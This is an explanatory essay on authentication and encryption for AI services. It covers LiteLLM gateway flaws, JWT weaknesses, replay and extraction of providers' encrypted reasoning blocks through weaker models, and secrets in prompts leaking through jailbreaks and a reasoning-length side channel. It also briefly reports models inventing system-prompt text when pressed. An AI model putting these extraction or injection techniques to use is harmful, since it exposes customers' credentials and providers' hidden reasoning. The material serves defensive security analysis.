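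| Requests between services or agents with different owners | HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) | The holder of a particular key signed the listed parts of the request | Which parts to insist on; rejecting repeats; finding out whose key it is |
| State that the client stores | AEAD, such as AES-256-GCM | The client can neither read the state nor alter it unnoticed | Unique nonces; what to include as associated data; limits on age and reuse |
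| Origin of images, audio and video | C2PA | The signer attached this history to this file | Which signers to trust; what to do with files that have no history |

With OAuth, a caller logs in at a dedicated login server, which issues an access token. The service checks the token and never handles the password. OAuth 2.1 combines the 2012 version with later security advice. It drops two older ways of obtaining a token and requires a program that collects a token after a user logs in to prove that it started the login.

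The tokens should expire quickly because people leave credentials exposed. Nurullah Demir of Stanford and colleagues scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 valid API credentials on public pages, according to a Register report reposted on SoylentNews. The credentials had been there for 12 months on average. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to almost anyone who found it.

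The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to outside tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. Under the November 2025 revision, a client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. A server that calls another service on the caller's behalf must not pass on the token it received. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and the revision cites OAuth 2.1 as a draft. MCP's maintainers changed these rules in March, June and November 2025, so a builder should work from the current revision rather than a tutorial.

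In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they may do. The paper asked for comments on a possible demonstration project and listed existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, as candidates for it. The paper imposes no requirements, but it offers little support for inventing a new login scheme for agents.

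HMAC suits two services with one owner, since both sides hold the same key and either could have made any message. When the owners differ, RFC 9421 lets the sender sign with a private key that the receiver never holds. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way. The signature covers only the parts of the request that the sender lists, so it covers the body only if those parts include a hash of it. If they don't, a receiver that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept a request whose body has been replaced.

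AES-GCM needs a fresh nonce, a number used once, for each message under a given key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker can learn how the two messages differ and may be able to forge others. NIST therefore limits a key with random 12-byte nonces to 2^32 messages. A service that encrypts a thousand blocks a second reaches that limit in about 50 days, so it has to change keys before then. The service also has to decide what to include as associated data. Leaving out the account allowed the replay of encrypted reasoning described earlier.

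C2PA is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera or image generator attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The signature shows who vouches for the record, but not that the record is true. Anyone can remove the record, so a file without one may still have come from a camera or generator that attaches them.

### LiteLLM: standards inside custom code

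LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects an organisation's programs to more than 100 model providers. It stores the organisation's key for each provider, issues its own keys to users, and decides what each user may do. None of this needs new cryptography, and LiteLLM mostly relies on familiar parts: secret keys, signed tokens and OAuth. But in 2026 researchers found many ways to bypass its checks, due to faults in the code around those parts.

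The simplest mistake concerned the master key, which gives full control of a gateway. The security company Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable gateways in February 2026. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted the default master key, `sk-1234`, which appears throughout the quick-start guides. Of these, 191 required no authentication and would presumably have accepted any key. The other 103 did check the key, but their owners had never changed it, so an attacker would need only one guess instead of 2^128.

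Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes decoy servers that received 569 requests over about six weeks in April and May 2026. Each request guessed a master key and carried code to run. The custom decision was to ship a key that works before any configuration. A gateway that generated a random key at installation, or refused to start without one, would be only slightly less convenient to try out.

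A random master key can still leak. On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM's developers committed a configuration file containing the master key to one of their internal systems to a public repository. They flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked that one. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, an attacker used the key on 10 October to reach the system and extract a GitHub token with owner-level access to all of the project's code. On 21 October the attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials, and it received about 49,000 downloads.

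The developers at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported the day after the release. They later concluded that the attacker had used the leaked key, which still worked four and a half months after the leak because it stayed valid until somebody remembered to revoke it. The release rules also failed to stop the attack. The developers had relaxed them earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker held stolen tokens from more than one.

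#### Unauthenticated tool sessions

Wiz also found that a caller could open an MCP session with a made-up one-character token, and so use an organisation's connected tools. LiteLLM can act as a gateway to tool servers that run their own OAuth login. The tokens those servers accept fail LiteLLM's own check, so its developers added a fallback that treated any token failing the check as the tool server's and let it through.

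GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) explains that the fallback replaced the failed result with an empty authentication object, which later code treated as a successful login. Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822*, a database entry produced with AI, adds that this happened whether or not the tool server used OAuth. Anyone could therefore reach a tool server that had no login of its own because its owner relied on the gateway. The Wiz entry also describes a second way to get past the gateway without logging in. Some addresses have to be readable without a login, and the gateway recognised them by searching for a marker anywhere in the address, including the part where callers can write anything.

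The custom design treated any unrecognised token as one that another system would check. Version 1.84.0 allows this fallback only if the operator has configured every tool server in the request for OAuth. Wiz saw attackers exploit the flaw on its decoy servers on 7 July, which it says was about ten weeks after the patch.

Security Arsenal's *LiteLLM Under Attack* (2026) presents Wiz's findings, published as *Off Guard*, as a single chain from the gateway's login to root access. Expert Insights more carefully explains that the session flaw reaches only the tools, while the flaw that let callers run code on the gateway required an administrator's key. The default master key met that requirement, and before version 1.82.0 a caller could use it to get root access inside the gateway's container with a single request.

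#### A cache that looked at twenty characters

In CVE-2026-35030, the LiteLLM gateway did not check a signed token closely enough. LiteLLM can accept JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a standard format with three parts: a header naming the signing algorithm, a body naming the user, and a signature. The gateway cached the login provider's answers to avoid asking repeatedly about the same user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms that the gateway looked up these answers by the first 20 characters of the token.

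Those characters are the same for every token with the same signing algorithm. JWT encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so 20 characters hold 15 bytes. With the common algorithm RS256, a typical header begins with the 15 bytes `{"alg":"RS256",`. The cache therefore distinguished users by text that contains nothing about them. An attacker could write a token that began the same way, and if a legitimate user's answer was in the cache, the gateway would give the attacker that user's identity and permissions.

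OSV's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.4 out of 10. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.0 and says it affected only gateways with JWT login switched on, which is not the default. The custom part of the design was a shortened lookup key. Using a SHA-256 hash of the whole token as the key would have taken no more code and been just as manageable.

#### The STAR Labs findings

The security company STAR Labs spent the spring of 2026 preparing to attack LiteLLM at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Its paper *Race Against The Patch* describes four complete attacks on four successive versions. The developers' patches broke most of these attacks within days. Each attack combined several small flaws, and each flaw came from a decision that was defensible at the time.

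- An optional setting kept the gateway running when its database was down. With the setting on, a caller whose key the gateway could not look up received the administrator's identity. Callers could also bring about the failure themselves, because each invented key tied up one of only ten database connections and nothing limited the rate of attempts.
- The gateway checked a restricted permission if it appeared at the top level of a request, but stored it unexamined if the caller put it inside a free-form metadata field. Later code read it from the metadata.
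- Permission to use one address covered every address that began with the same text, so a single short entry opened a whole family of administrative functions.
- Users could edit their own records, and a user's record included the user's role. The function for creating users refused to let ordinary users hand out the administrator role, but the function for updating them did not.
- A function for new users gave out the user's API key to anyone who had the identifier of the invitation, with no login. The developers had in effect made a record number into a password.
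- Administrators could write the name of a stored secret in a setting, and the gateway would fill in its value. It did the same for settings that ordinary users supplied, then sent the result to a server the user had chosen. That was enough to obtain the master key.

Two weeks earlier, the developers had blocked the last of these, but only for settings that arrived with a live request, not for ones already saved in the database. STAR Labs concluded that the gateway should have rejected such references when it stored them, because too many pieces of code could fill them in later.

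Other teams found some of the same weaknesses. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user could become an administrator and run code on the server. A report through the project's bug bounty identified a flaw in the API key check that LiteLLM calls an SQL injection, meaning a caller's input could become part of a database command. The security company Check Point, whose findings appear in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, observed that the two LiteLLM flaws it found belonged to well-understood classes of error, as do nearly all the flaws above.

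It is more useful to ask what a service does when a check cannot finish, and whether the value it checked is the same one it later acts on, than to ask only whether it uses OAuth and signed tokens, which would have taught a reviewer very little about LiteLLM. With the first question, the reviewer would have found the database setting and the tool sessions, and with the second, the metadata field and the token cache. Both questions are much easier to answer when every request goes through one piece of authorization code that refuses by default.

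### When the standard itself is at fault

Standards fail too, and the JSON Web Token (JWT) is probably the best example. Its specification, published in 2015, lets a token's header specify any of several signing algorithms. One permitted value is "none", intended for tokens already protected by other means, and the specification required every conforming library to support it.

That March, the researcher Tim McLean reported that several libraries chose how to verify a token based on its header, which the caller controls. If the header was set to "none", they accepted the token without any signature, so a caller could write in any user name. He also described a subtler attack on services that sign tokens with a private key and verify them with a public one. If a caller changed the header to name HMAC, which uses a single secret for both signing and verifying, some libraries would use the public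 key as that secret. Since everyone has the public key, anyone could compute a valid tag.

The designers share the blame with the libraries, because they put the choice of algorithm in a part of the token that the recipient reads before verifying anything. Formal guidance took five years to arrive. RFC 8725, published in February 2020, requires libraries to let a service set the list of algorithms it accepts and to refuse all others. Each key must work with only one algorithm, and a library should accept "none" only if the application explicitly asks for it. The RFC also covers checks that many services had skipped, such as whether the token was meant for them.

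So "use a standard" is incomplete advice, because a builder who adopts JWTs without following RFC 8725 may introduce a well-known vulnerability. I don't think this favors custom designs, however. McLean's report helped everyone who used the format. Library developers could fix their code, and a builder today can close the vulnerability with one line of configuration. When somebody found the fault in LiteLLM's token cache, only LiteLLM's users gained a fix, and a similar fault in a private gateway might have gone unreported for years.

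The JWT case is a reason to prefer standards with fewer options. A company that both issues and checks its own tokens doesn't need to let them specify an algorithm, because it can use HMAC with SHA-256 every time.

### When a custom design is justified

Some custom code is unavoidable because no standard specifies which of a company's users may edit which record. Designing a new verification mechanism is a larger step, justified only under certain conditions.

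1. No standard provides the guarantee. It helps to write the guarantee down in one sentence first, such as "nobody without the key can alter this note", because most such sentences turn out to describe a row of the table above. Flickr's signature would have failed here. Watermark detectors, safety classifiers and checks that a server ran a particular model generally pass.
2. The custom part does only what the standards cannot. A watermark detector needs its own statistics, but it can use an ordinary random key, and the company can put an ordinary login in front of it.
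3. The team can estimate how many queries an attacker would need, and can show the calculation to someone who doubts it. "We couldn't break it" is not an estimate.
4. The company can replace the mechanism quickly, and a break would not hand over everything at once. LiteLLM's master key fails on the second count even when it is random.
5. Somebody outside the team has tried to break the mechanism with the full design in front of them, before it protects anything valuable.

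A mechanism that meets the first condition but not the others may still be worth running. Its output can alert staff or add to other evidence, but it shouldn't be the only check a caller must pass to get something valuable.

Speed and size are usually weak reasons for departing from a standard, though they are the ones engineers give most often. An HMAC of a short message takes on the order of a microsecond, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. If 32 bytes is too long for a tag, the HMAC specification allows the service to keep only the first 16.

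## Tying an accepted item to its user, session and model

Authenticated encryption shows that nobody has altered a ciphertext, but the designer must still decide where the service will accept it. In 2026, outside researchers read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without finding any fault in the encryption. The providers' checks confirmed that each encrypted block was genuine, but not that it came from the same customer, conversation or model as the current request.

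### Why customers hold the encrypted reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all its thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy in a field called "signature". The main commercial reason for hiding the full text is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. The reasoning is better training material than answers alone because it shows how the model reached them. It may also contain private data, or dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

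The model still needs its earlier reasoning to carry on with a task. For example, a coding assistant might think about a bug and ask the customer's program to run a test. The result arrives in a new request, and the server may have kept nothing from the previous one. In this arrangement, called stateless, the customer's program stores the conversation and sends all of it back every time. This suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data, and the provider doesn't need a large database. To make the reasoning available for the next request, the provider encrypts it and sends it with the answer, and the customer's program sends it back. OpenAI's specification, quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, tells developers who manage their own conversations to return the encrypted reasoning this way.

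The encryption was meant to stop customers from reading the model's reasoning or changing it, because a customer who could write the model's earlier thoughts could steer what it did next. AEAD prevents both reading and changing. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) notes that no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme as of July 2026, so most of what outsiders know comes from testing.

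### Green's replay tests

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a weekend in May 2026 that he spent testing blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The core of each block was a random-looking string that grew when the model thought for longer. Anthropic's blocks contained 12-byte values that looked like nonces for AES-GCM or a similar cipher. He found no sign of a digital signature, despite the field's name. Altering a block produced an error, and so did swapping part of one block into another.

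Both services accepted unaltered blocks that came from another account, were out of order, or had been moved to a different session. An authentication tag can't reveal any of these moves, because copying a block elsewhere changes none of the values the tag depends on.

Acceptance alone didn't prove that a model had read the text. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed the block into a new session on another account, and the same number came out with no prompting. Usually, though, replayed blocks had no visible effect. When he had told the first model to keep something to itself, later sessions mostly followed that instruction too, so he had no dependable way to read a block. (He did find that a block's length can leak information about a secret.)

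Green inferred that each provider was probably using one global key for all its customers. The replays don't prove this, because a server with a separate key for each account would also have accepted them if it chose the key by an identifier in the block. Either way, the server did not check that the block came from the account making the request. Leaking a global key would expose every customer's reasoning, and if the cipher is AES-GCM, a large provider would soon reach its limit on messages per key. Deriving a separate key for each account from a master key would help with that limit and also tie each block to an account.

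OpenAI evidently had some kind of account check before Green's tests. In February 2026, *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) described OpenAI rejecting blocks because the organisation recorded in the encrypted content did not match the one making the request. A user of OpenAI's coding app posted the same error in *Codex App*. The check may not have stopped Green because Green's accounts belonged to one organisation, or because it covered only some models or routes. In July, Panfilov and colleagues decoded OpenAI blocks that strangers had published. The first explanation cannot account for that, so the check must not have run on at least one route.

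### A weaker model as the decryption oracle

Panfilov and colleagues distinguished three levels of what they call compatibility.

- Across sessions, customers can reuse their own blocks in a different order or conversation. This lets them put genuine reasoning into an invented history.
- Across users, a customer can submit a block from somebody else's session.
- Across models, a block that one model produced also works in a request to another.

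The third level made it possible to read the blocks. Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and may also filter the output, but their cheaper models often have weaker protection. The server decrypts a valid block for whichever compatible model the caller names, so an attacker can send a strong model's block to a weaker one and get it to copy the text into its visible answer. The attacker doesn't have to learn the key or get past the strong model's defences. Vaudenay's padding attack needed about 128 queries for each byte, whereas this one can recover a whole block in one reply.

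In early July 2026, every Gemini model in the tests accepted blocks from every other. The Claude models also accepted each other's blocks, except that only Fable 5 accepted Fable 5's, which suggests that Anthropic already had a way to restrict them. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models accepted each other's blocks and those of the older models, while each older model accepted only its own. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6 as decoders. A single fixed request worked on Haiku throughout the main test, but Luna took much more trial and error.

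A weak model asked to copy a text might shorten it or make something up, and the researchers had no originals to compare with, so they compared token counts. Providers charge for reasoning by the token, and the API therefore reports how many reasoning tokens each answer took. The researchers gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and recorded those counts. They then decoded each block and sent the text back to the original model as ordinary input to get a second count. In a web summary, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 between the two counts for all three providers, with 82 to 89 per cent of the decoded texts within 5 per cent of the original length.

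Matching lengths don't prove that the decoded words match the real text, and the researchers concede that they could not verify every token. But a decoder that invented text would be unlikely to produce the right length on problem after problem. Some decoded blocks also contained private details absent from the visible conversation, which is hard to explain unless the decoder was reading the real text.

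The attack was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that using Haiku to decode 10,000 blocks, with 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per block, would cost about 720 US dollars, or seven cents a block.

### Secrets in published transcripts

Developers often publish transcripts of an AI agent's work, for instance so that others can reproduce an experiment. The researchers collected 6,708 of these transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They then used a language model to label the contents and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data.

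These totals include benchmark runs in which the agent worked for a fictional person with an invented passport and payment card. Panfilov and colleagues list 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys from real user sessions. That makes 126, so most of the credentials apparently came from real users, but much of the personal data did not. Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but those blocks came from 328 sessions, about one in twenty. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them and do not report how many still worked.

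Cleaning the visible text did not always help, because 64 of 704 sensitive items from genuine sessions appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The cleaning itself was a common source of leaks. When a user asked an agent to remove the secrets from a session, the model would first list them in its hidden reasoning. The user could then publish the cleaned transcript without being able to see the list inside the reasoning block.

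An attacker can also use replay to plant an instruction in a published block. When somebody later resumes the session, a model may follow that instruction as if it were its own reasoning.

### Adding the context to the encryption

The standard repair is to put the block's context into the associated data. If *K* is the key, *N* the nonce and *R* the reasoning, the server computes

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, R, A), \qquad A = (\text{account},\ \text{conversation},\ \text{model},\ h),$$

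where *h* is a hash of everything that came before the block. Decryption succeeds only if the server supplies the same *A* again.

Suppose Ann asks Claude Opus to fix a failing test.

1. The server hashes the standing instructions, the list of tools and Ann's message to get *h*. It encrypts the reasoning with *A* = (Ann, conversation 7, Opus, *h*) and sends the block to her program.
2. Ann's program returns the block with the test result. The server builds *A* again, taking the account from her login and the model from her request. It computes *h* from the messages that now come before the block. Everything matches, and Opus continues.
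3. Ben finds the block in a public transcript and submits it. The server puts Ben's account in *A*, and decryption fails.
4. Ann sends the block to Haiku, or rewords her first message and sends it to Opus. The model differs in one case and *h* in the other, so decryption fails both times.

The server has to build *A* from information it can trust. If it read the account from an unencrypted label on the block, Ben could submit Ann's label with Ann's block, and the check would pass. The conversation number is a weak field because a stateless server has no record of conversations and must take the number from the caller, so Ann can give any conversation the number 7. The fields also need an unambiguous encoding, for the same reason that Flickr's parameters needed separators.

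| Field | Replay it stops | Feature it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A stranger submitting a published block | Continuing a conversation under another login or organisation |
| Conversation | Accidental mixing of one customer's conversations; deliberate mixing only if the server keeps its own record | Copying or branching a conversation |
| Model | A strong model's block going to a weaker model | Switching models partway through |
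| Hash of earlier turns | A genuine block in an invented or edited history | Editing, trimming or summarising earlier messages |

Panfilov and colleagues call the account field the simplest and easiest fix, and on its own it would have protected the published transcripts. But it can also block legitimate requests. When the user who posted in *Codex App* reached a usage limit and switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key, OpenAI refused to continue the conversation. Kankute and colleagues had customers whose gateways spread requests over several OpenAI organisations or regions. If a gateway chooses at random among four separate organisations, on average three out of four follow-up requests will go to one that can't decrypt the block. LiteLLM now sends any request with encrypted content back to the deployment that produced that content.

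Requiring an exact match on the model field would block useful switches, such as when a model is overloaded or has refused a request. Anthropic's later documentation, *Thinking*, describes a more flexible rule that lists which models can read which other models' blocks. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.1 and loses it when it moves from Fable 5.1 down to Opus 5.5, but it continues either way. A server can implement such a rule by recording the producing model in the associated data and looking up whether the requested model may read that model's blocks.

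### What the history check costs developers

The hash of earlier turns causes the most trouble, because ordinary programs routinely edit their histories. Many put the current time in the standing instructions, or add a reminder to one request and delete it from the next. Long conversations also need compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary so that the conversation fits in the model's input.

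According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, the API checks whether the standing instructions, the tools and every earlier message are unchanged. If anything differs, it rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen that option, drops the affected reasoning blocks. Each block also records the one before it, so a program can remove reasoning from the start of a conversation but not from the middle. For images, the check covers the image itself and not its web address, so a new link to the same image causes no problem, but a fixed link to a screenshot that changes invalidates later blocks.

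A program can still compact its own history by summarising everything in one message and leaving out all the old reasoning. If it keeps recent messages word for word after a summary, it must remove their reasoning blocks, because the model wrote those blocks after the full history, which the summary has replaced. The server can also compact the history without triggering the check, which compares only what the customer sent. As an alternative to other kinds of editing, Anthropic lets developers add instructions or withdraw tools in a new message partway through the conversation.

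These changes take work, and Anthropic introduced them gradually. At first, it enforced the history check by default only on Fable 5.1, for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, though older accounts could opt in. Anthropic later listed seven models with the check. For four of them (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. In the documented features, the more demanding history check came before the simpler account check. I would choose the opposite order to protect customers' secrets.

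A stricter check will also reject more legitimate requests when something goes wrong. On 23 January 2026, before any of these changes, a fault caused errors when customers moved genuine blocks between Anthropic's API and the Amazon and Google services that also offer Claude. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms. Even after the fix, blocks created that night could fail on a different platform. A builder should therefore decide in advance how to handle a genuine block that fails the check. It is often better to drop the reasoning so that the conversation can continue.

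### The researchers' own proposal

In an appendix, Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser design intended to preserve branching, compaction and changes of model. It puts the user's identity in the associated data and links the blocks in a chain:

$$\tau_{n+1} = H(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(\tau_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1).$$

*H* is a hash function, and the salts are extra values mixed into it. The server puts the resulting hash in the associated data of the next block, so each block depends on the one before. The appendix defines τ as the reasoning in a block, but in the formula τ is also a hash, so an implementer would have to decide which meaning to use.

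The formula includes neither the customer's messages nor the model, so Ann could send her whole conversation to a weaker model in the original order, add a request to copy the reasoning, and pass the check. The researchers acknowledge this and answer that an attacker would now need a full session instead of a single block. But Ann already has the full session. A public transcript may contain it too, so the check has to rely on the user field to stop Ben. Elsewhere the researchers suggest rejecting blocks from any other model version. That would stop Ann from using a weaker model, but it would also prevent the model switching they try to keep in the appendix.

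For compaction, the appendix suggests a Merkle tree. The server hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It can then discard the blocks and keep only the root. Anyone can later show that a block belonged to the session by presenting it with the neighbouring hashes on its path. For 1,024 blocks, that takes ten hashes. The order of the surviving blocks can also still be checked. However, the server has to store a root for every session, so the design is no longer fully stateless.

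Another goal in the appendix is that no service ever accepts the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because a stateless customer resends earlier blocks with every request. A server could count each block once per turn, but it would have to remember which turns it had seen and allow for programs that retry requests after a network failure.

None of this protects blocks that are already public, since their associated data lacks the new fields. The appendix's remedy is to retire the old keys and refuse everything encrypted under them. For a limited period, the service would accept both formats, and customers with paused work could exchange old blocks for new ones after proving that the session was theirs. Strangers could also submit published blocks during that period, so a provider has to weigh the convenience of extending it for some customers against the added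 exposure for others.

### Keeping the reasoning on the server

A provider could store the reasoning and send the customer only a random identifier, so a published transcript would contain no encrypted text. Panfilov and colleagues say this would rule out replay and extraction, but that is true only if the server checks the identifier properly. It must confirm that the stored reasoning belongs to the caller's account, or Ben can submit Ann's identifier just as he submitted her block. It must also control which models receive the reasoning, or Ann can still send it to a weaker one.

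Customers who have asked the provider to retain nothing may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of storage, because stored reasoning is retained data. An example block from Panfilov and colleagues is 36,180 characters long, or about 27 kilobytes before text encoding. A service producing a thousand such blocks every second would generate about 2.3 terabytes a day, or 70 terabytes a month. A large provider could afford that, although it would also need backups and fast access from every data centre.

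Developers also lose some control over their conversations. In July 2025, a developer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that OpenAI would not return encrypted reasoning for responses it had stored. The developer could no longer move a conversation between projects partway through or resume it after 30 days.

The provider can also delete the reasoning after each answer and have the model reason from scratch next time. This leaves nothing to replay, but the model may repeat work or continue without the reasons for its earlier steps. Deletion suits short question-and-answer services better than agents that work for hours.

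### Extraction after the August fixes

Panfilov and colleagues report that their main extraction results were no longer reproducible by August 2026 because the providers made changes after receiving their findings. Their web summary describes the fix as largely stricter validation, such as hashing session information into the encrypted block. Anthropic's documentation from around the start of September describes such a check, but it was enforced by default only for Fable 5.1 and new accounts. Some other change may therefore have stopped the attack on older Claude models.

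The attack still worked through at least one other route. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues used a variant of it to extract full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They sent every request through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which they describe as unpatched at the time of writing. Google had already blocked the attack on Gemini. The paper gives no dates for the data collection, so some of the traces may be older. But it cites the August paper and dates one detail of OpenAI's token counts to September 2026, which suggests that the attack still worked through Azure around then. More than 99 per cent of the extracted texts matched the reported length to within 1 per cent, or to within OpenAI's rounding.

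So the August claim seems right for the providers' own APIs but too broad as a claim about the models. A provider that sells the same model through several clouds has to make the fix in each one. It helps to include the user, session and model as associated data in the decryption step, so that decryption fails if the gateway supplies the wrong values. With a separate comparison, a gateway that omits the check can still decrypt the block. The provider must also retire the old keys, or any gateway it missed will keep accepting blocks in the old format.

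### A model that reads a block can repeat it

Even a perfect context check leaves one way to extract the text. Ann can continue her own conversation with the original model and ask it to repeat its reasoning. The check passes because the account, the model and all the earlier messages match, and every conversation continues with a new message. Only the model's training and any output filters can stop it from complying. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning, and it has a separate refusal category for such cases.

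Hiding the full text may also do less against distillation than providers hope. Javaheri and colleagues gave a small model the summaries and final answers that the APIs return openly and had it write out plausible reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on the result, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. It did about as well on hard mathematics problems as a student that had learned from the extracted original reasoning. The experiment covered only small students and mathematics, so results may differ for larger models or other tasks.

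A plausible reconstruction of a customer's password is useless to a thief, so account binding clearly helps protect passwords even if competitors can learn enough from summaries. Customers should still remove reasoning blocks before publishing a transcript. Anyone who has already published a transcript with these blocks should replace every credential the agent handled, because retiring the provider's key does not affect copies that somebody has already decoded.

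## Keeping secrets out of the language model

A model can repeat whatever it reads, including secrets that developers give it. Some developers put a password in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and tell the model to help only callers who supply the password. Others train a passphrase into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the phrase unlocks certain functions. Some attack detectors test whether a model can still repeat a secret word. All three designs give a language model a job that ordinary code usually does.

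### Comparing a secret and reasoning over it

Code that checks a password tests only whether two strings are equal. The caller supplies one string and cannot change the test. A language model doing the same check receives the secret and the caller's message as a single stretch of text, and the message can contain instructions. The caller can therefore ask for other information about the secret, such as its first letter or a word that rhymes with it.

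An attacker needs far fewer queries to learn a secret if they can ask about parts of it. A yes/no reply to a guess at a whole 128-bit key reveals almost nothing, but if the attacker can ask about one bit at a time, 128 truthful replies reveal the key.

Filtering the model's answers for the secret does not reliably keep it from leaking. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) classifies the methods that players of a game used to get a password out of a model. Some players asked for a hint or a rhyme. Others had the model answer in another language or put extra characters between the letters, which gets past a filter that searches for the exact word.

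In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) measured how well models check passwords. They generated 500 scenarios, each with a password and a piece of confidential information in the system prompt, and for each sent one request with the password and one without. GPT-4o revealed nothing to callers without the password, but it also refused about 17 per cent of those who had it. Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, printed the password itself in 36 per cent of requests made without it.

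The researchers then added a fixed jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's training. Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused every request without the password, but now refused only 40 per cent of them. GPT-4o still refused them all, but it now served only 38 per cent of the callers with the right password. Newer models may well do better, but a string comparison makes neither kind of error.

Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails none of 500 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and the rate could be higher against an attacker, who does not choose requests at random. The scoring counted only exact copies of the password or the information as leaks, so it would have treated a translation or a hint as a correct refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash also often included the password in its reasoning summary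 while keeping it out of the answer.

### Green's reasoning-length experiment

Hiding both the reasoning and the answer still leaves the length of the reasoning visible. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, which also describes his replay tests, Green used that length to recover a secret that a model never printed.

The application's prompt contained the secret and strict instructions not to reveal it. Acting as the caller, Green asked the model to reason about one bit of the secret and do a simple computation if it was 0 or a long checksum if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model did not break its instructions, but it reasoned for longer when the bit was 1. A caller could see the difference in the size of the encrypted reasoning block and in the token count.

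Green tried this on one byte, hexadecimal A3, with 10 trials for each of its eight bits. Response time gave a similar signal, so the method should also work for someone who sees only a chat window.

At the same rate, a 16-byte secret, which has 128 bits, would take 1,280 trials. Even at a minute each, run one after another, these would take less than a day. This estimate assumes that the service doesn't block the repeated requests and that the model can pick out the hundredth bit of a long secret as reliably as the third. It also assumes that ten trials nearly always give the correct value of a bit. If they did so 99 per cent of the time, the attacker would have a 92 per cent chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right, but only a 28 per cent chance of getting all 128 bits of the longer secret right. Success with one byte therefore doesn't show that the longer attack would work as well,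 although an attacker could repeat the trials for any doubtful bits.

The attack might also need fewer trials, because the caller can increase the timing difference by asking for a longer checksum, and by the averaging formula a larger difference takes fewer samples to detect. In a timing attack on a string comparison, the server's code fixes that difference.

Green also tried and failed to extract the providers' own system prompts one letter at a time. He concluded that the GPT-5 models and Claude have no such prompt when a developer calls them through the API. Both still produced replies stating that they had one, and further pressing produced plausible but made-up texts. He didn't try the public chat websites, where he says such prompts do exist. An attacker who extracts text from a model therefore needs an independent way to check whether it is real. A password is easy to check because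 the attacker can try it.

OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his findings, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. The signal comes from how much work the model does, so better encryption would not help. A service could pad the blocks and hide the token counts, but it would also have to delay every quick reply to match the slowest. Green suggests checking a request against policy before the model starts to reason about it, though he points out that such a check often requires reasoning itself.

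### Known-answer detection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the email, the assistant may follow the hidden instructions instead.

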